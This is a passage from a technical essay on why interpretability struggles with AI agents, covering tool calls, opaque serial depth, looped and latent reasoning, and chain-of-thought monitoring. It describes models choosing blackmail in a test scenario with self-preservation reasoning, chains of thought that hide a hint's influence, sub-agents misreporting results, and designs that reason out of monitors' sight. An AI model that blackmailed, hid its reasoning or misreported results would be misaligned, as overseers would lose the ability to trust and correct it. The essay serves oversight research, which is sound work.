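1. The tool's name, description and inputs are the same in both versions, and both scripts print "B". If the rest of the context is also the same, the two contexts match token for token: $C_{\text{price}} = C_{\text{list}}$.
2. With the weights fixed, the activations are a function $g$ of the context, so $A_{\text{price}} = g(C_{\text{price}}) = g(C_{\text{list}}) = A_{\text{list}}$.
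3. Any method of reading the activations is a function $m$ of those activations and the weights, so $m(A_{\text{price}}) = m(A_{\text{list}})$.
4. A method that gives the same result in both versions can't tell them apart.

This holds for probes, sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders and any method researchers may invent later. It also holds for activation patching, because the same change to the same activations has the same effect. If the two scripts are equally likely to begin with, the best possible method will be right half the time.

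The argument relies only on the fact that the same prompt gives the same activations, which is true of any network whose output depends only on its weights and input. It holds even without the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts give different activations.

In practice, the activations may not match to the last digit. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that a hosted model's outputs can vary even at temperature 0, the setting that always picks the most probable token. Rounding errors depend on the order of the arithmetic, which can change with the number of requests the server handles together. A local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed repeats its runs exactly. The variation comes from how the server groups requests, so it doesn't help an inspector identify the script.

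The condition that the rest of the context is the same matters more, because real tools often print more than a letter. If the price script also printed each supplier's total, the contexts would differ, and so would the activations. But then the inspector could find the difference by reading the text, and someone could write the script to print false totals.

### What earlier passes reveal

The argument applies only to passes whose context doesn't include the script. An inspector who also has recordings of earlier passes may learn more, depending on where the code came from.

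If the model has just written the script, the script is still in the context when "B" comes back, so the activations differ between the price script and the list script. Reading the script is a simpler way to tell them apart. The activations from when the model wrote the script may help explain its choice. For example, they might show whether it used the fixed list because it took the list to be company policy or to avoid processing 10,000 quotes. By Wednesday's session, only the saved "B" remains, so the argument applies in full to that session's activations.

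A script's text may not fully determine what it prints, because the output can also depend on variables left by earlier calls. Cheng and colleagues treat an agent's text history and the contents of the sandbox where its code runs as separate parts of the agent's state. After each call, the history gains the code and its printed output, while the variables stay in the sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, newer versions of that tool can keep the interpreter's state between calls. If an earlier call removed rows from a variable named `quotes`, a later script that ranks `quotes` will leave those rows out. The history contains the command that removed the rows but may not show which rows they were.

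An agent can also run code it imported or found. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* describes folders of instructions and scripts that Claude can use when a task calls for them. When Claude runs a script, only the output enters its context, and that output might be just "Validation passed". Agent Skills' *Using scripts*, a guide to the open standard for such folders, advises developers to write good help text because agents learn how to use a script mainly from that text.

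In this case, earlier passes can show why the model chose the script and how it interpreted the help text, but not that the help text is wrong. If the model opened the source file before running it, the inspector can study how the model interpreted the code, but the file may rely on other packages that the model never opened. Anthropic warns that even a trustworthy skill can become unsafe if its dependencies change.

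With a remote service, earlier passes usually reveal only what the model asked for and why. The service may also contain a learned model. Many translation systems are neural networks, and some agents hand tasks to a sub-agent, which is another language model with its own context. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) compared sub-agents with fixed code for running the checks that follow an alarm. On 1,500 past alarms, switching to fixed code reduced the error rate from 2.8% to 1.8% with one model and from 1.7% to 0.8% with another.

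Some sub-agents had used a similar but wrong measurement. Others had reached the right conclusion but reported it incorrectly to the main agent. An inspector can't tell a correct report from an incorrect one with the same wording by reading the main agent's activations. Reading the sub-agent's activations might reveal the difference, but the inspector would need access to them and would have to count the sub-agent as part of the system to be interpreted.

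### Why a program's text doesn't reveal its output

A model can correctly represent every line of a script in its context without representing the script's output, so its activations may not show what the script will do.

One reason is that the model may not have the data. It writes the travel-budget script before anything has fetched the expenses, so it couldn't predict the names even with perfect understanding.

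The other reason is that somebody has to do the computation. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, illustrate this with an idealized hash function, which assigns each input a random string of $m$ bits. A model with an interpreter can look up the string, while a model without one has to guess. If $p$ is the probability that the model with the interpreter writes a particular correct solution, the probability for the same model without it is

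$$q = p \cdot 2^{-m}.$$

For $m = 256$, that is practically zero. Real hash functions are a weaker example, because their instructions are public and a model could in principle work through them in writing. Lin and Xu's other argument covers such cases. A loop that checks 10 million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write as code, but checking them one by one in text would take many millions.

If the context contains both a program and all its data, the program's output is present in the activations, but a probe may not be able to decode it.

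Models can predict what some programs do. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trained models on written explanations of real program runs and found that models can learn to simulate code step by step, including their own. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) describes earlier tests in which leading models came close to specialized software at judging whether a program would ever stop, but often failed to produce proofs that a machine could check.

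An inspector might therefore be able to read the output a model expects. The expectation can be wrong, and running the code doesn't always correct it. Cheng and colleagues describe a counting problem for which Qwen3-30B-Thinking calculated 75.625 in text, which is impossible for a count. The model then wrote a script that repeated its mistaken assumptions and rounded the result down without warning. The model answered 75, but the correct answer was 88. Activations might accurately show that the model took 75 as confirmed, but finding the mistake requires checking the mathematics.

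Training can also lead a model to imitate an interpreter it doesn't have. When Cheng and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen3 model only on examples that used Python and then took Python away, the model wrote programs, made up their outputs and continued from those. Its accuracy without tools fell from 54.3% to 34.1%.

### A language model as a computer's processor

A theoretical result seems relevant to where an agent's work takes place. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape of symbols. At each step it reads one symbol, and that symbol and its current state determine what it writes, which way it moves along the tape and its next state. A universal Turing machine can run any program if the tape starts with the right symbols.

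A language model that always picks the most probable token, has a limited context and keeps nothing outside it can't be universal, because it can only ever be in a finite number of situations. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that an external memory removes this limit. The model was Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, with its weights unchanged, and the memory was a simple store of named values. Together they simulated a universal machine with 15 states and two symbols. Each cycle works as follows:

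1. Ordinary code fetches the prompt for the current state and inserts the symbol at the current tape position.
2. The model outputs a line such as `op="%[B]" %[i]="0" i+=1`, which means "switch to state B, write 0 and move right".
3. Pattern-matching code reads this line and updates the memory, and the next cycle begins.

Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state ignores the symbol, so there are 29 different prompts. Schuurmans ran the model on all 29 and got the correct line each time. That completes the proof, because the simulation never uses any other prompt.

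In this system, the model applies one rule per cycle. The memory stores the program and its data, and ordinary code keeps track of the tape position, which the model never receives. A chess program and a payroll program would use the same 29 prompts, so the activations from a single cycle can't show which is running. A table with 29 entries could replace the model, so the system can be universal even though the model does very little. Schuurmans also found the model's behavior brittle. It couldn't reliably handle "if-then-else" instructions, so the prompts use only "if-then".

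In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) wrote that the pattern-matching code weakened the earlier result by doing some of the computation. Their new version drops that code and uses one prompt that makes Gemini 1.5 Pro apply 2,027 rules correctly. The software adds each output to the end of a string, while the window that the model reads moves along from the start. Gemini applies all the rules, but once the string is longer than the window, something outside the network has to store the rest.

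Neither result shows that real agents do most of their computation outside the model. An agent with a Python interpreter is trivially universal, because Python is universal without any language model. Schuurmans limited the surrounding code to simple pattern matching to avoid such a trivial result.

Universality limits what an inspector can predict. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop. The same must hold for a universal system built from a language model and unlimited memory. An inspector could understand how the model handles all 29 prompts and still have no general way to tell whether the system will finish a given task.

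### Logging and rerunning the tools

A defender of interpretability can reply that tools are often easier to inspect than activations. To find out which script printed "B", the manager can open the file. If the code is hard to follow, the manager can multiply all of Supplier B's prices by ten and run the script again. The price script will then print another supplier's letter, while the list script will still print "B".

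Researchers have learned a good deal about agents from logs alone. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) studied 120 runs by three programming agents, totaling 2,822 steps. They labeled about 14,000 relationships between the agents' written thoughts, actions and results. One label marks cases where an agent misread a result, such as by taking a failed test as a sign that it had fixed the bug.

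This reply is convincing for a short script that the company owns. It supports the view that people can understand agents, but not the claim that activations are enough, since the manager gets the answer from the script. Logs are also incomplete, because they don't record whether the model relied on a tool's result. When Claude Opus 4.6 got 492 from a rigged tool and answered 491, the researchers needed its activations to find out that it had used its own calculation.

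Large tools are harder to inspect. A ranking script may import packages with far more code than anyone will read, and some programs take hours to rerun. Tests with altered data show only what happens in the cases tested. If a script used the fixed list only for orders above a certain size, a test with a small order would not detect this.

*Chronicle* (2026) explains that rerunning an agent rarely reproduces a failure, partly because the model's output varies and partly because the agent's tools read data that has since changed. *Chronicle* replays saved results instead. It reproduced each of six recorded failures identically 20 times without calling the model. But such a replay would return the saved "B" without ranking the suppliers again, so it couldn't show whether the ranking was right.

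*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes this kind of controlled replay from a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again. It adds that saved responses aren't enough if the agent makes a new request the second time. To redo Tuesday's ranking, the manager would need the script, its packages and the file of quotes as they were on Tuesday.

Closed tools are the hardest to check. If a remote service ranks the suppliers, the company's log contains only the request and the answer. The manager can send test quotes to the service, but the operator may have changed the service since Tuesday. If the service uses a neural network to rank suppliers, even the operator may be unable to explain the ranking, and interpreting that network is a separate problem.

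The records may also belong to different organizations. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes an option that lets customers run an agent's tools on their own computers, while Anthropic runs the software loop around the model. The customer then holds the logs of what the tools did, and Anthropic holds the weights needed to study the model's activations, so neither can examine both without the other's help.

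This assumes the logs are accurate. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works related to tracing what agents do and found that few reported any way to detect tampering with the records. An employee who put Supplier B at the top of the fixed list might also be able to edit the log.

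## Computation spread over many forward passes

A script runs outside the network, but a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out, is computed entirely by the network over many forward passes. An inspector might be able to explain every one of those passes and still be unable to explain the answer.

### How many steps fit in one pass

A network with 80 layers applies all 80 to every token, whether the question is easy or hard. It can do a huge amount of work in parallel across positions. But a step that needs the result of another step has to come after it, and the fixed number of layers limits how many steps can run in sequence.

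Suppose a transformer reads which of five cups hides a ball, then reads a list of a thousand swaps of the cups, and has to say where the ball ends up. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, explain why this is hard for a transformer that answers immediately. Such a transformer can only solve problems in the class $\mathsf{TC}^0$, which contains problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input is. Most complexity theorists believe that following the cups isn't in this class.

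Writing helps because each new token starts a new pass at the bottom layer. If the model writes the ball's position after every swap, each pass only has to handle one swap. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from the number of tokens it writes before answering, for an input of length $n$:

| Tokens written | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only those in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
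| About $\log n$ | At most those a computer can solve with about $\log n$ bits of working memory |
| About $n$ | All those a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the cups |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The lower bounds come from a construction in which the transformer simulates one step of a Turing machine with each token it writes. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that the gains never stop. For any reasonable $r(n) \geq n$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$,

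$$\mathrm{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathrm{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}),$$

where $\mathrm{CoT}(r(n))$ is the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing on the order of $r(n)$ tokens.

These theorems concern what some choice of weights could do with idealized attention on inputs of unlimited length, not what a trained model has learned. But experiments also suggest that writing out intermediate steps helps. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites an early test in which a 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of a set of grade-school word problems with written steps and 5.2% after being trained to answer without them. In the file-lock experiments, reasoning before each command also prevented most violations.

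### A multiplication in three stretches

Suppose a model multiplies 47 by 86 and writes:

$$47 \times 80 = 3760, \qquad 47 \times 6 = 282, \qquad 3760 + 282 = 4042.$$

One stretch of passes writes 3760, another writes 282, and the last adds them to get 4042.

Someone who inspected only the last few passes, even with perfect tools, would find an addition. That describes those passes accurately but doesn't show that the model was multiplying. In earlier passes, the model split 86 into 80 and 6 and then did the two smaller multiplications.

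In the last stretch, the model may work out 4042 directly from 47 and 86, since the question is still in the context, and write the sum of 3760 and 282 without relying on it. Claude Opus 4.6 did something similar when it called a rigged tool but relied on its own answer of 491. To test for this, the inspector could change 282 to 292 in the text and let the model continue. If it writes 4052, it probably added the written numbers, whereas 4042 would mean it got the answer some other way or noticed the error. Neither result would show how the model arrived at 3760 in the earlier passes.

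### What later passes get from the key-value cache

Later passes receive the written digits and also the key-value cache, which holds keys and values from every layer at every earlier position. These can encode results that the model never wrote down. For example, while writing 3760, the network might also have estimated that the final answer would be a little over 4,000, and the last passes could use that estimate through attention.

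The cache can't extend the chain of dependent steps, though. Attention in layer 30 reads keys and values computed from earlier positions' activations at the input to that layer. If a result first appears in layer 60 of an earlier position, later positions can use it only above layer 60. It can return to the first layer only as a written token.

An inspector has to account for the cache even though the text and weights determine everything in it. Changing 282 to 292 in the text changes both the written number and all the unwritten results that depend on it. To separate the two, the inspector would have to leave the text alone and patch the cached keys and values.

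### Opaque serial depth

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure how much serial computation a system can do without writing anything people can read. They treat a whole run as one circuit, in which each written token connects one copy of the network to the next. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through this circuit that doesn't pass through something readable.

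The same function can have many circuits, some deeper than others, so the definition uses the shallowest one of reasonable size. If $u$ is a readable node and $f^u$ is the function that computes it from earlier readable nodes, then

$$\text{opaque serial depth} = \max_u \; \min_{C \text{ computes } f^u} \; \max_{P \text{ in } C} \mathrm{length}(P),$$

where $C$ is a circuit and $P$ is a path through it. Nobody can search all possible circuits, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues compute an upper bound from the network's actual operations:

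1. Mark the readable nodes, which for an ordinary language model are the input and output tokens.
2. Start at one of them and trace back through the operations that produced it.
3. Count a simple operation on one or two numbers as one step. Count a sum of $n$ numbers as $\log_2 n$ steps, rounded up, because a circuit can add the numbers in pairs.
4. Stop wherever the trace reaches another readable node, and keep the longest path.
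5. Repeat for every readable node and take the largest result.

In a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output, the layers contribute 2, 4 and 3 steps, for a depth of 9. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum context lengths, the bound on depth is 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. These are steps of arithmetic, so a depth of 4,490 does not mean 4,490 steps of reasoning.

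Longer contexts barely raise the bound. For the 1-billion-parameter model, it is $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ for a context of $T$ tokens, so doubling the context adds eight steps. A longer chain of thought therefore lets the model do far more computing in total but barely changes how much it can do between one readable token and the next.

A memory that people can't read removes the bound. Suppose the purchasing agent saved activation vectors between sessions instead of notes. In each session, it would read the previous vector, compute further and store a new one. After 200 sessions, the newest vector could be the result of 200 consecutive sessions of computation, with nothing readable in between. The number of layers and the context length would not limit this chain of computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the number of calls would limit it, but that this limit would probably be too high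 to be reassuring.

The measure depends heavily on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest deciding this by testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the node alone. They also suggest looking at how the node was trained, since a model trained to imitate human writing is likely to use words roughly as people do.

### Redwood Research's version

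Sheffield and others at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, turned the second suggestion into a rule that a company can apply before it trains a model. In Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a node counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

- The model learned to produce its outputs by imitating material that people understand, such as text or code.
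- Nobody has since added outputs with no such meaning.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat those outputs as another kind of data, such as an encoding of activations.

They call the result NLS depth, for depth between "natural-language-rooted" nodes. Their circuits can use any function of two 32-bit numbers as a single step, so the figures come out lower than Brown-Cohen and colleagues'. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of $d$ entries and a context of $S$ tokens,

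$$\text{NLS depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\big).$$

Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, vectors of 1,152 entries and a context of 32,768 tokens, which gives $26 \times (44 + 15 + 17) = 1{,}976$. Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954 from a detailed calculation.

They also state that a model reasoning in ordinary text has the same NLS depth over an entire run as in a single pass at maximum context length. This holds even if the model saves text notes, compacts its history into a text summary or exchanges text messages with other agents, because in each case the computation passes through words before it continues.

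That follows from the definition, and it is useful to know that a purchasing agent's notes don't give it a hidden channel for unlimited reasoning. But the notes may not explain the agent's choices. "Supplier B is preferred" would count as readable even though it omits the reason. The measure also ignores how legible a chain of thought is. If training gradually turns a model's reasoning into gibberish, its NLS depth stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues chose this so that companies could calculate the figure in advance. They also leave tools out of the system, so Tuesday's script could take millions of steps in a row without adding to the NLS depth.

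The formula can also give too high a figure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, has an unusually high NLS depth, largely because each of its 61 layers twice runs a small, repeated calculation that normalizes 16 numbers. This adds about 12,200 steps, though no one thinks the model could plan anything with them. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their definition.

### Models that reason without writing

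Some newer designs let a model compute for longer between words. In latent reasoning, the network passes vectors from one step to the next instead of tokens. Meta's COCONUT, for example, feeds the last layer's output back in as the next input. A thousand such steps give a thousand times the NLS depth of one pass, because the model writes no readable text between them.

A looped transformer instead sends each token through the same layers several times before producing the next token. Looping through all the layers $k$ times multiplies the depth by $k$. That may be harmless, since two loops through 60 layers are about as deep as one pass through 120. In one variant, though, the loops share a key-value cache, so early loops at later positions can use results from late loops at earlier ones. The depth then grows with the number of tokens.

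How opaque these designs are depends partly on what researchers can read from the vectors. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) studies a Google model that drafts a whole block of tokens at once and revises it in up to 48 rounds. Between rounds, the model passes on its current draft and a vector for each position. If those vectors count as unreadable, the bound on its opaque serial depth is 608,016, which is 28.6 times the bound for the corresponding ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B. Counting them as readable reduces the bound to 1.1 times Gemma's.

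Engels and colleagues tested which figure is fairer by reducing each vector to a mixture of the model's most probable tokens. Keeping the top eight, or only those with a probability above 3%, left the model's scores on mathematics, coding and science tests intact. The tokens above 3% were mostly guesses at what the final text would contain at or near the same position. This is good evidence that little was hidden in these vectors. Engels and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for other designs or after more training on outcomes. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that interpretability will be able to replace a readable chain of thought.

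The issue became public in September 2026, when safety experts reacted with alarm to reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). Safety researchers say the model reasons less in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

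That rules out anything like a thousandfold increase, but it leaves room for a smaller one. Sheffield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. OpenAI reports in its system card that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than those of earlier models, though the cause is unclear. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) doubts that looping explains the shorter reasoning and suggests that a better model makes fewer mistakes and so needs less space to correct them.

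Both explanations may be partly right. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without writing as they predict text more accurately, and after some architecture changes. It predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

An inspector with the weights can still record the activations of every loop and latent step, so these designs don't affect premise 3. They make premise 4 harder to satisfy, because the inspector has to extract from the activations information that used to be in the text.

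### Tokens as the state of a computation

Even when a model writes out its steps, the text may not describe how the model reached them. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a person who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval the person can read the board, think and add one word. The board would fill up with whatever the person needs to continue, some of it perhaps in a private shorthand, but it would leave out most of the thinking.

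If $S_k$ is the text after $k$ passes, $\mathcal{M}$ is the model including its sampling, and $\oplus$ means appending a token, then

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k).$$

Levy and colleagues call the text the computation's state because only the text carries the computation forward. A state has to contain what the next step needs, but it doesn't have to record how the last step worked. The text would be the same whether the 3760 in the multiplication came from multiplying 47 by 8 and adding a zero or from subtracting 240 from 4,000.

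Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number depends on all the earlier ones, so the program needs the earlier numbers to calculate 42, but listing them doesn't explain how it did the calculation. A second program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back. It would work just as well, but its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and a reader who assumed these were the Catalan numbers would be wrong about all of them.

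This shows that a model's text *could* mean something different to the model than to its readers. Whether it usually does is an empirical question. Levy and colleagues cite many studies in which written reasoning left out something that had influenced the answer. But they accept that training on human language may push models to use words in their ordinary sense, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues think a chain of thought often lays out the reasoning. For 47 × 86, the written steps are probably a fair outline of what happened, but they leave out the details of each step.

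### Finding the sentences that matter

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied what pieces of reasoning do by removing them and seeing what changed. They used a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters and chose ten mathematics problems that it solved 25–75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect solution. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

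For each sentence $S_i$, they had the model continue 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it, so that it wrote a new sentence $T_i$ in its place. They kept the replacements that differed in meaning and compared the final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big].$$

$A$ is the answer with the original sentence, $A'$ is the answer with a replacement, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart their distributions are.

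Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step mattered more than sentences that did calculations. With an older method, in which Bogdan and colleagues stopped the model after each sentence and forced it to answer, calculations appeared to matter most. Both results make sense. In the multiplication, a forced answer would improve a lot once the model has written 282. But the decision to split 86 into 80 and 6 almost always leads the model to write 282, so resampling the calculation changes little.

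Reasoning models also tend to restate an idea after someone removes it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the rest of the text. They tested four models in a scenario where a model can blackmail a man over an affair. Sentences about the importance of the model's own survival disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail had much more influence. A person reading the transcript might easily have mistaken self-preservation for the motive.

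The results from Macar and colleagues are also a reason for caution about tests like changing 282 to 292. When they inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, the model's behavior barely changed. Sentences with similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail altogether. A model may ignore or correct text it would not have written, so an edit that has no effect doesn't prove that the original text had none.

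In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and found 40 questions where the hint made a wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied its first sentence, its first two sentences and so on into a prompt without the hint, and had the model finish each version 100 times.

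The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, without a jump at any one sentence. The hint had slightly affected many choices along the way, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. With a hint, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often. An inspector would therefore be unlikely to find a single forward pass in which the hint determined the answer.

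### Whether recording every pass is enough

Consider a large model with 80 layers and 8,192 entries in each residual-stream vector, stored at two bytes per entry. Each token then takes

$$80 \times 8192 \times 2 = 1{,}310{,}720 \text{ bytes},$$

or about 1.3 megabytes. A long agent run of a million tokens would take 1.3 terabytes, while its text would fit in a few megabytes.

The inspector can save the text alone, including every token the sampler picked, and recompute the activations from it. This is faster than the original run because the network can process many known tokens in parallel. Recomputing requires access to the weights and the exact context of every call, including any text that compaction later removed, so a company that saves both has in effect recorded every pass.

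Such a record would include the passes that multiplied 47 by 80, the passes that multiplied 47 by 6, and the passes that added the results, but not an account of how they fit together. Engels and colleagues distinguish *variable transparency*, which means that people understand snapshots of a model's state, from *algorithmic transparency*, which means that they can use those snapshots to work out how the model reached its output. A perfect reading of every activation would provide the first but not necessarily the second.

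To connect the passes in the multiplication example, a researcher would have to show that the model chose to split 86, that this choice led to the two smaller products, and that the final passes took their numbers from the text instead of working out the answer again. Each claim is about a link between passes, so testing it means changing something in one pass and observing another.

This is manageable with three stretches, but a typical solution in Bogdan and colleagues' study had about 4,200 tokens, which makes nearly 9 million pairs of an earlier and a later token. They consider explanations of single passes too fine-grained for reasoning models and work with sentences instead, which leaves about 10,000 pairs for a solution of 144 sentences. Resampling a solution of that length 100 times from every sentence still requires generating some 30 million tokens, and the result shows which sentences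 influenced which, but not how the network produced that influence.

Bogdan and colleagues also tried to find the links between sentences from inside the network. They blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. The results agreed loosely with those from resampling in 19 of 20 solutions. The average correlation was 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention measures direct effects, while resampling also picks up indirect ones. Still, the two methods gave rather different accounts of which sentences influenced which, even though the researchers had every activation and could rerun the model as often as they liked.

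## Activation tools applied to an agent's whole run

Bogdan and colleagues resampled the reasoning of a model working alone on a fixed problem. An agent's problem keeps changing, because each action affects what the agent receives next.

### A web agent that names missing page elements

Aghzal and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carry out tasks on live websites, such as finding a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the site of the car retailer CarMax. At each step, the prompt contained the task, a simplified version of the page, up to three earlier steps and a list of available actions, from which the model had to choose one. On the CarMax site, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list, when it could have clicked a "Shop" link. Across 300 runs the model took 2,071 actions, and 32.6% of them named page elements that weren't available. Aghzal and colleagues call these actions hallucinated.

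The logit lens gives some idea of what went wrong. When the model was about to name a missing element, its later layers favored words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore". These are common labels on websites, so the model seems to have used a reasonable strategy that didn't fit the page.

A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted hallucinated actions with an AUROC of 0.80, before the model had written anything. Aghzal and colleagues also used probe weights to steer the model, by adding a multiple of this vector to its activations:

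$$\hat v = -\frac{w/\sigma}{\lVert w/\sigma\rVert}.$$

Here $w$ contains the probe's weights and $\sigma$ is the spread of each activation entry in the training data. The minus sign makes the vector point toward valid actions.

Steering worked best at layer 17, at the token where the model starts to specify a page element. It corrected 85.4% of hallucinated actions and broke 7.0% of valid ones. If those rates held for all 2,071 actions, the share that named missing elements would fall from 32.6% to about 9.5%. That estimate is rough because, judging from the percentages, the test set probably had only about 41 hallucinated actions. At twice the strength, steering corrected no hallucinated actions and broke 97% of valid ones.

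The vector's effect also depended on how the prompt presented the actions. When Aghzal and colleagues changed the list of actions from JSON to a numbered list, the same vector corrected only 58.1% of hallucinated actions, and the probes became less accurate. A developer might make a formatting change like that without thinking of it as a change to the agent.

They had less success finding the parts of the network responsible. They multiplied the output of each feed-forward layer (the part of a layer that transforms information already at a position) by ten, and added noise to each attention head. Some of these changes broke valid actions, but they produced strings such as "VAR-1000000000", which look nothing like the model's usual mistakes. The best combination of changes, which strengthened every attention head in layer 22 and weakened three feed-forward layers, corrected 8.9% of hallucinated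 actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text didn't help either. The features that best separated hallucinated actions from valid ones mostly promoted unrelated words.

### What the standard methods assume

Aghzal and colleagues trace these difficulties to assumptions that usually hold in simpler experiments. In a typical patching experiment, a researcher asks a model where the Eiffel Tower is, then replaces "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum". The answer changes from Paris to Rome, and the researcher can look for the few activations that account for the change.

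This depends on *localizability*, the assumption that a small number of components and input positions account for the behavior. Aghzal and colleagues used patching to show that the action list mattered in the web agent. After they corrupted the list with noise, restoring the original activations raised the probability of "Search" by up to 0.36, compared with less than 0.02 for the task description. But the result doesn't identify which property of the list led the model to "Search".

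Which input was important also varied from step to step. In half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same element name earlier in the run. In those steps, corrupting the action list did not change the agent's choice, because it could recover the name from its history. An inspector who tested only the list might wrongly conclude that the agent never used the list.

The purchasing agent has the same kind of backup. Wednesday's context contains both the note "Supplier B is preferred" and the script's saved result, "B". If an inspector corrupts the note and the agent still orders from Supplier B, the note may still have mattered, since the saved result alone could be enough. To find out, the inspector would have to corrupt each one separately and then both together. A long history may contain many such copies.

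Patching also assumes *stationarity*, meaning that the two runs stay comparable. Aghzal and colleagues tried to build matched pairs by removing the agent's chosen action from the list. This caused a hallucinated action in only 38% of cases. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs only 28% of the time, and the pages it had reached in the two runs shared about half their words. Swapping activations between runs on such different pages doesn't isolate the effect of one change.

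The early probe result contradicts *temporal locality*, the assumption that a decision is represented at the step and position where the error appears. If the probe can predict a bad action before the model starts writing, someone who examines only the token that names the missing button will probably miss part of the cause, which may lie several steps earlier.

In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, an earlier version of the study, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues add a "closed-system" assumption, that everything needed for an explanation is inside the model. This assumption fails for agents, as premise 1 does in its broad sense, because the same computation can succeed or fail depending on the state of a website. They also argue that testing an agent's behavior isn't enough, since tests may miss rare failures and don't explain the ones they find.

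That reply is reasonable, although the case study explains only part of one failure in one small model. It also doesn't compare the 0.80 probe with a text classifier that reads the same prompt, which might do nearly as well by recognizing pages that have no search box.

### Replaying a run without its plan

Two runs diverge when each agent acts on its own output. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, avoid this by making both runs follow the same path. Their method, replay pairing, has four steps:

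1. An agent starts a household task in a text-based simulator. Before its second action, a message asks it for a step-by-step plan, and the plan stays in its history.
2. As the agent continues, record the activations at the last prompt token before each action.
3. Replay the same actions and observations without the request for a plan or the plan itself. Record the activations again, and discard any new output.
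4. Compare the two vectors, $h_{\text{plan}}$ and $h_{\text{no plan}}$, at each action and layer:

$$\text{contrast} = 1 - \cos(h_{\text{plan}}, h_{\text{no plan}}).$$

A contrast of 0 means that the vectors point in the same direction. For Llama-3.1-70B on 80 tasks, the average contrast fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. For the 8-billion-parameter version, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068.

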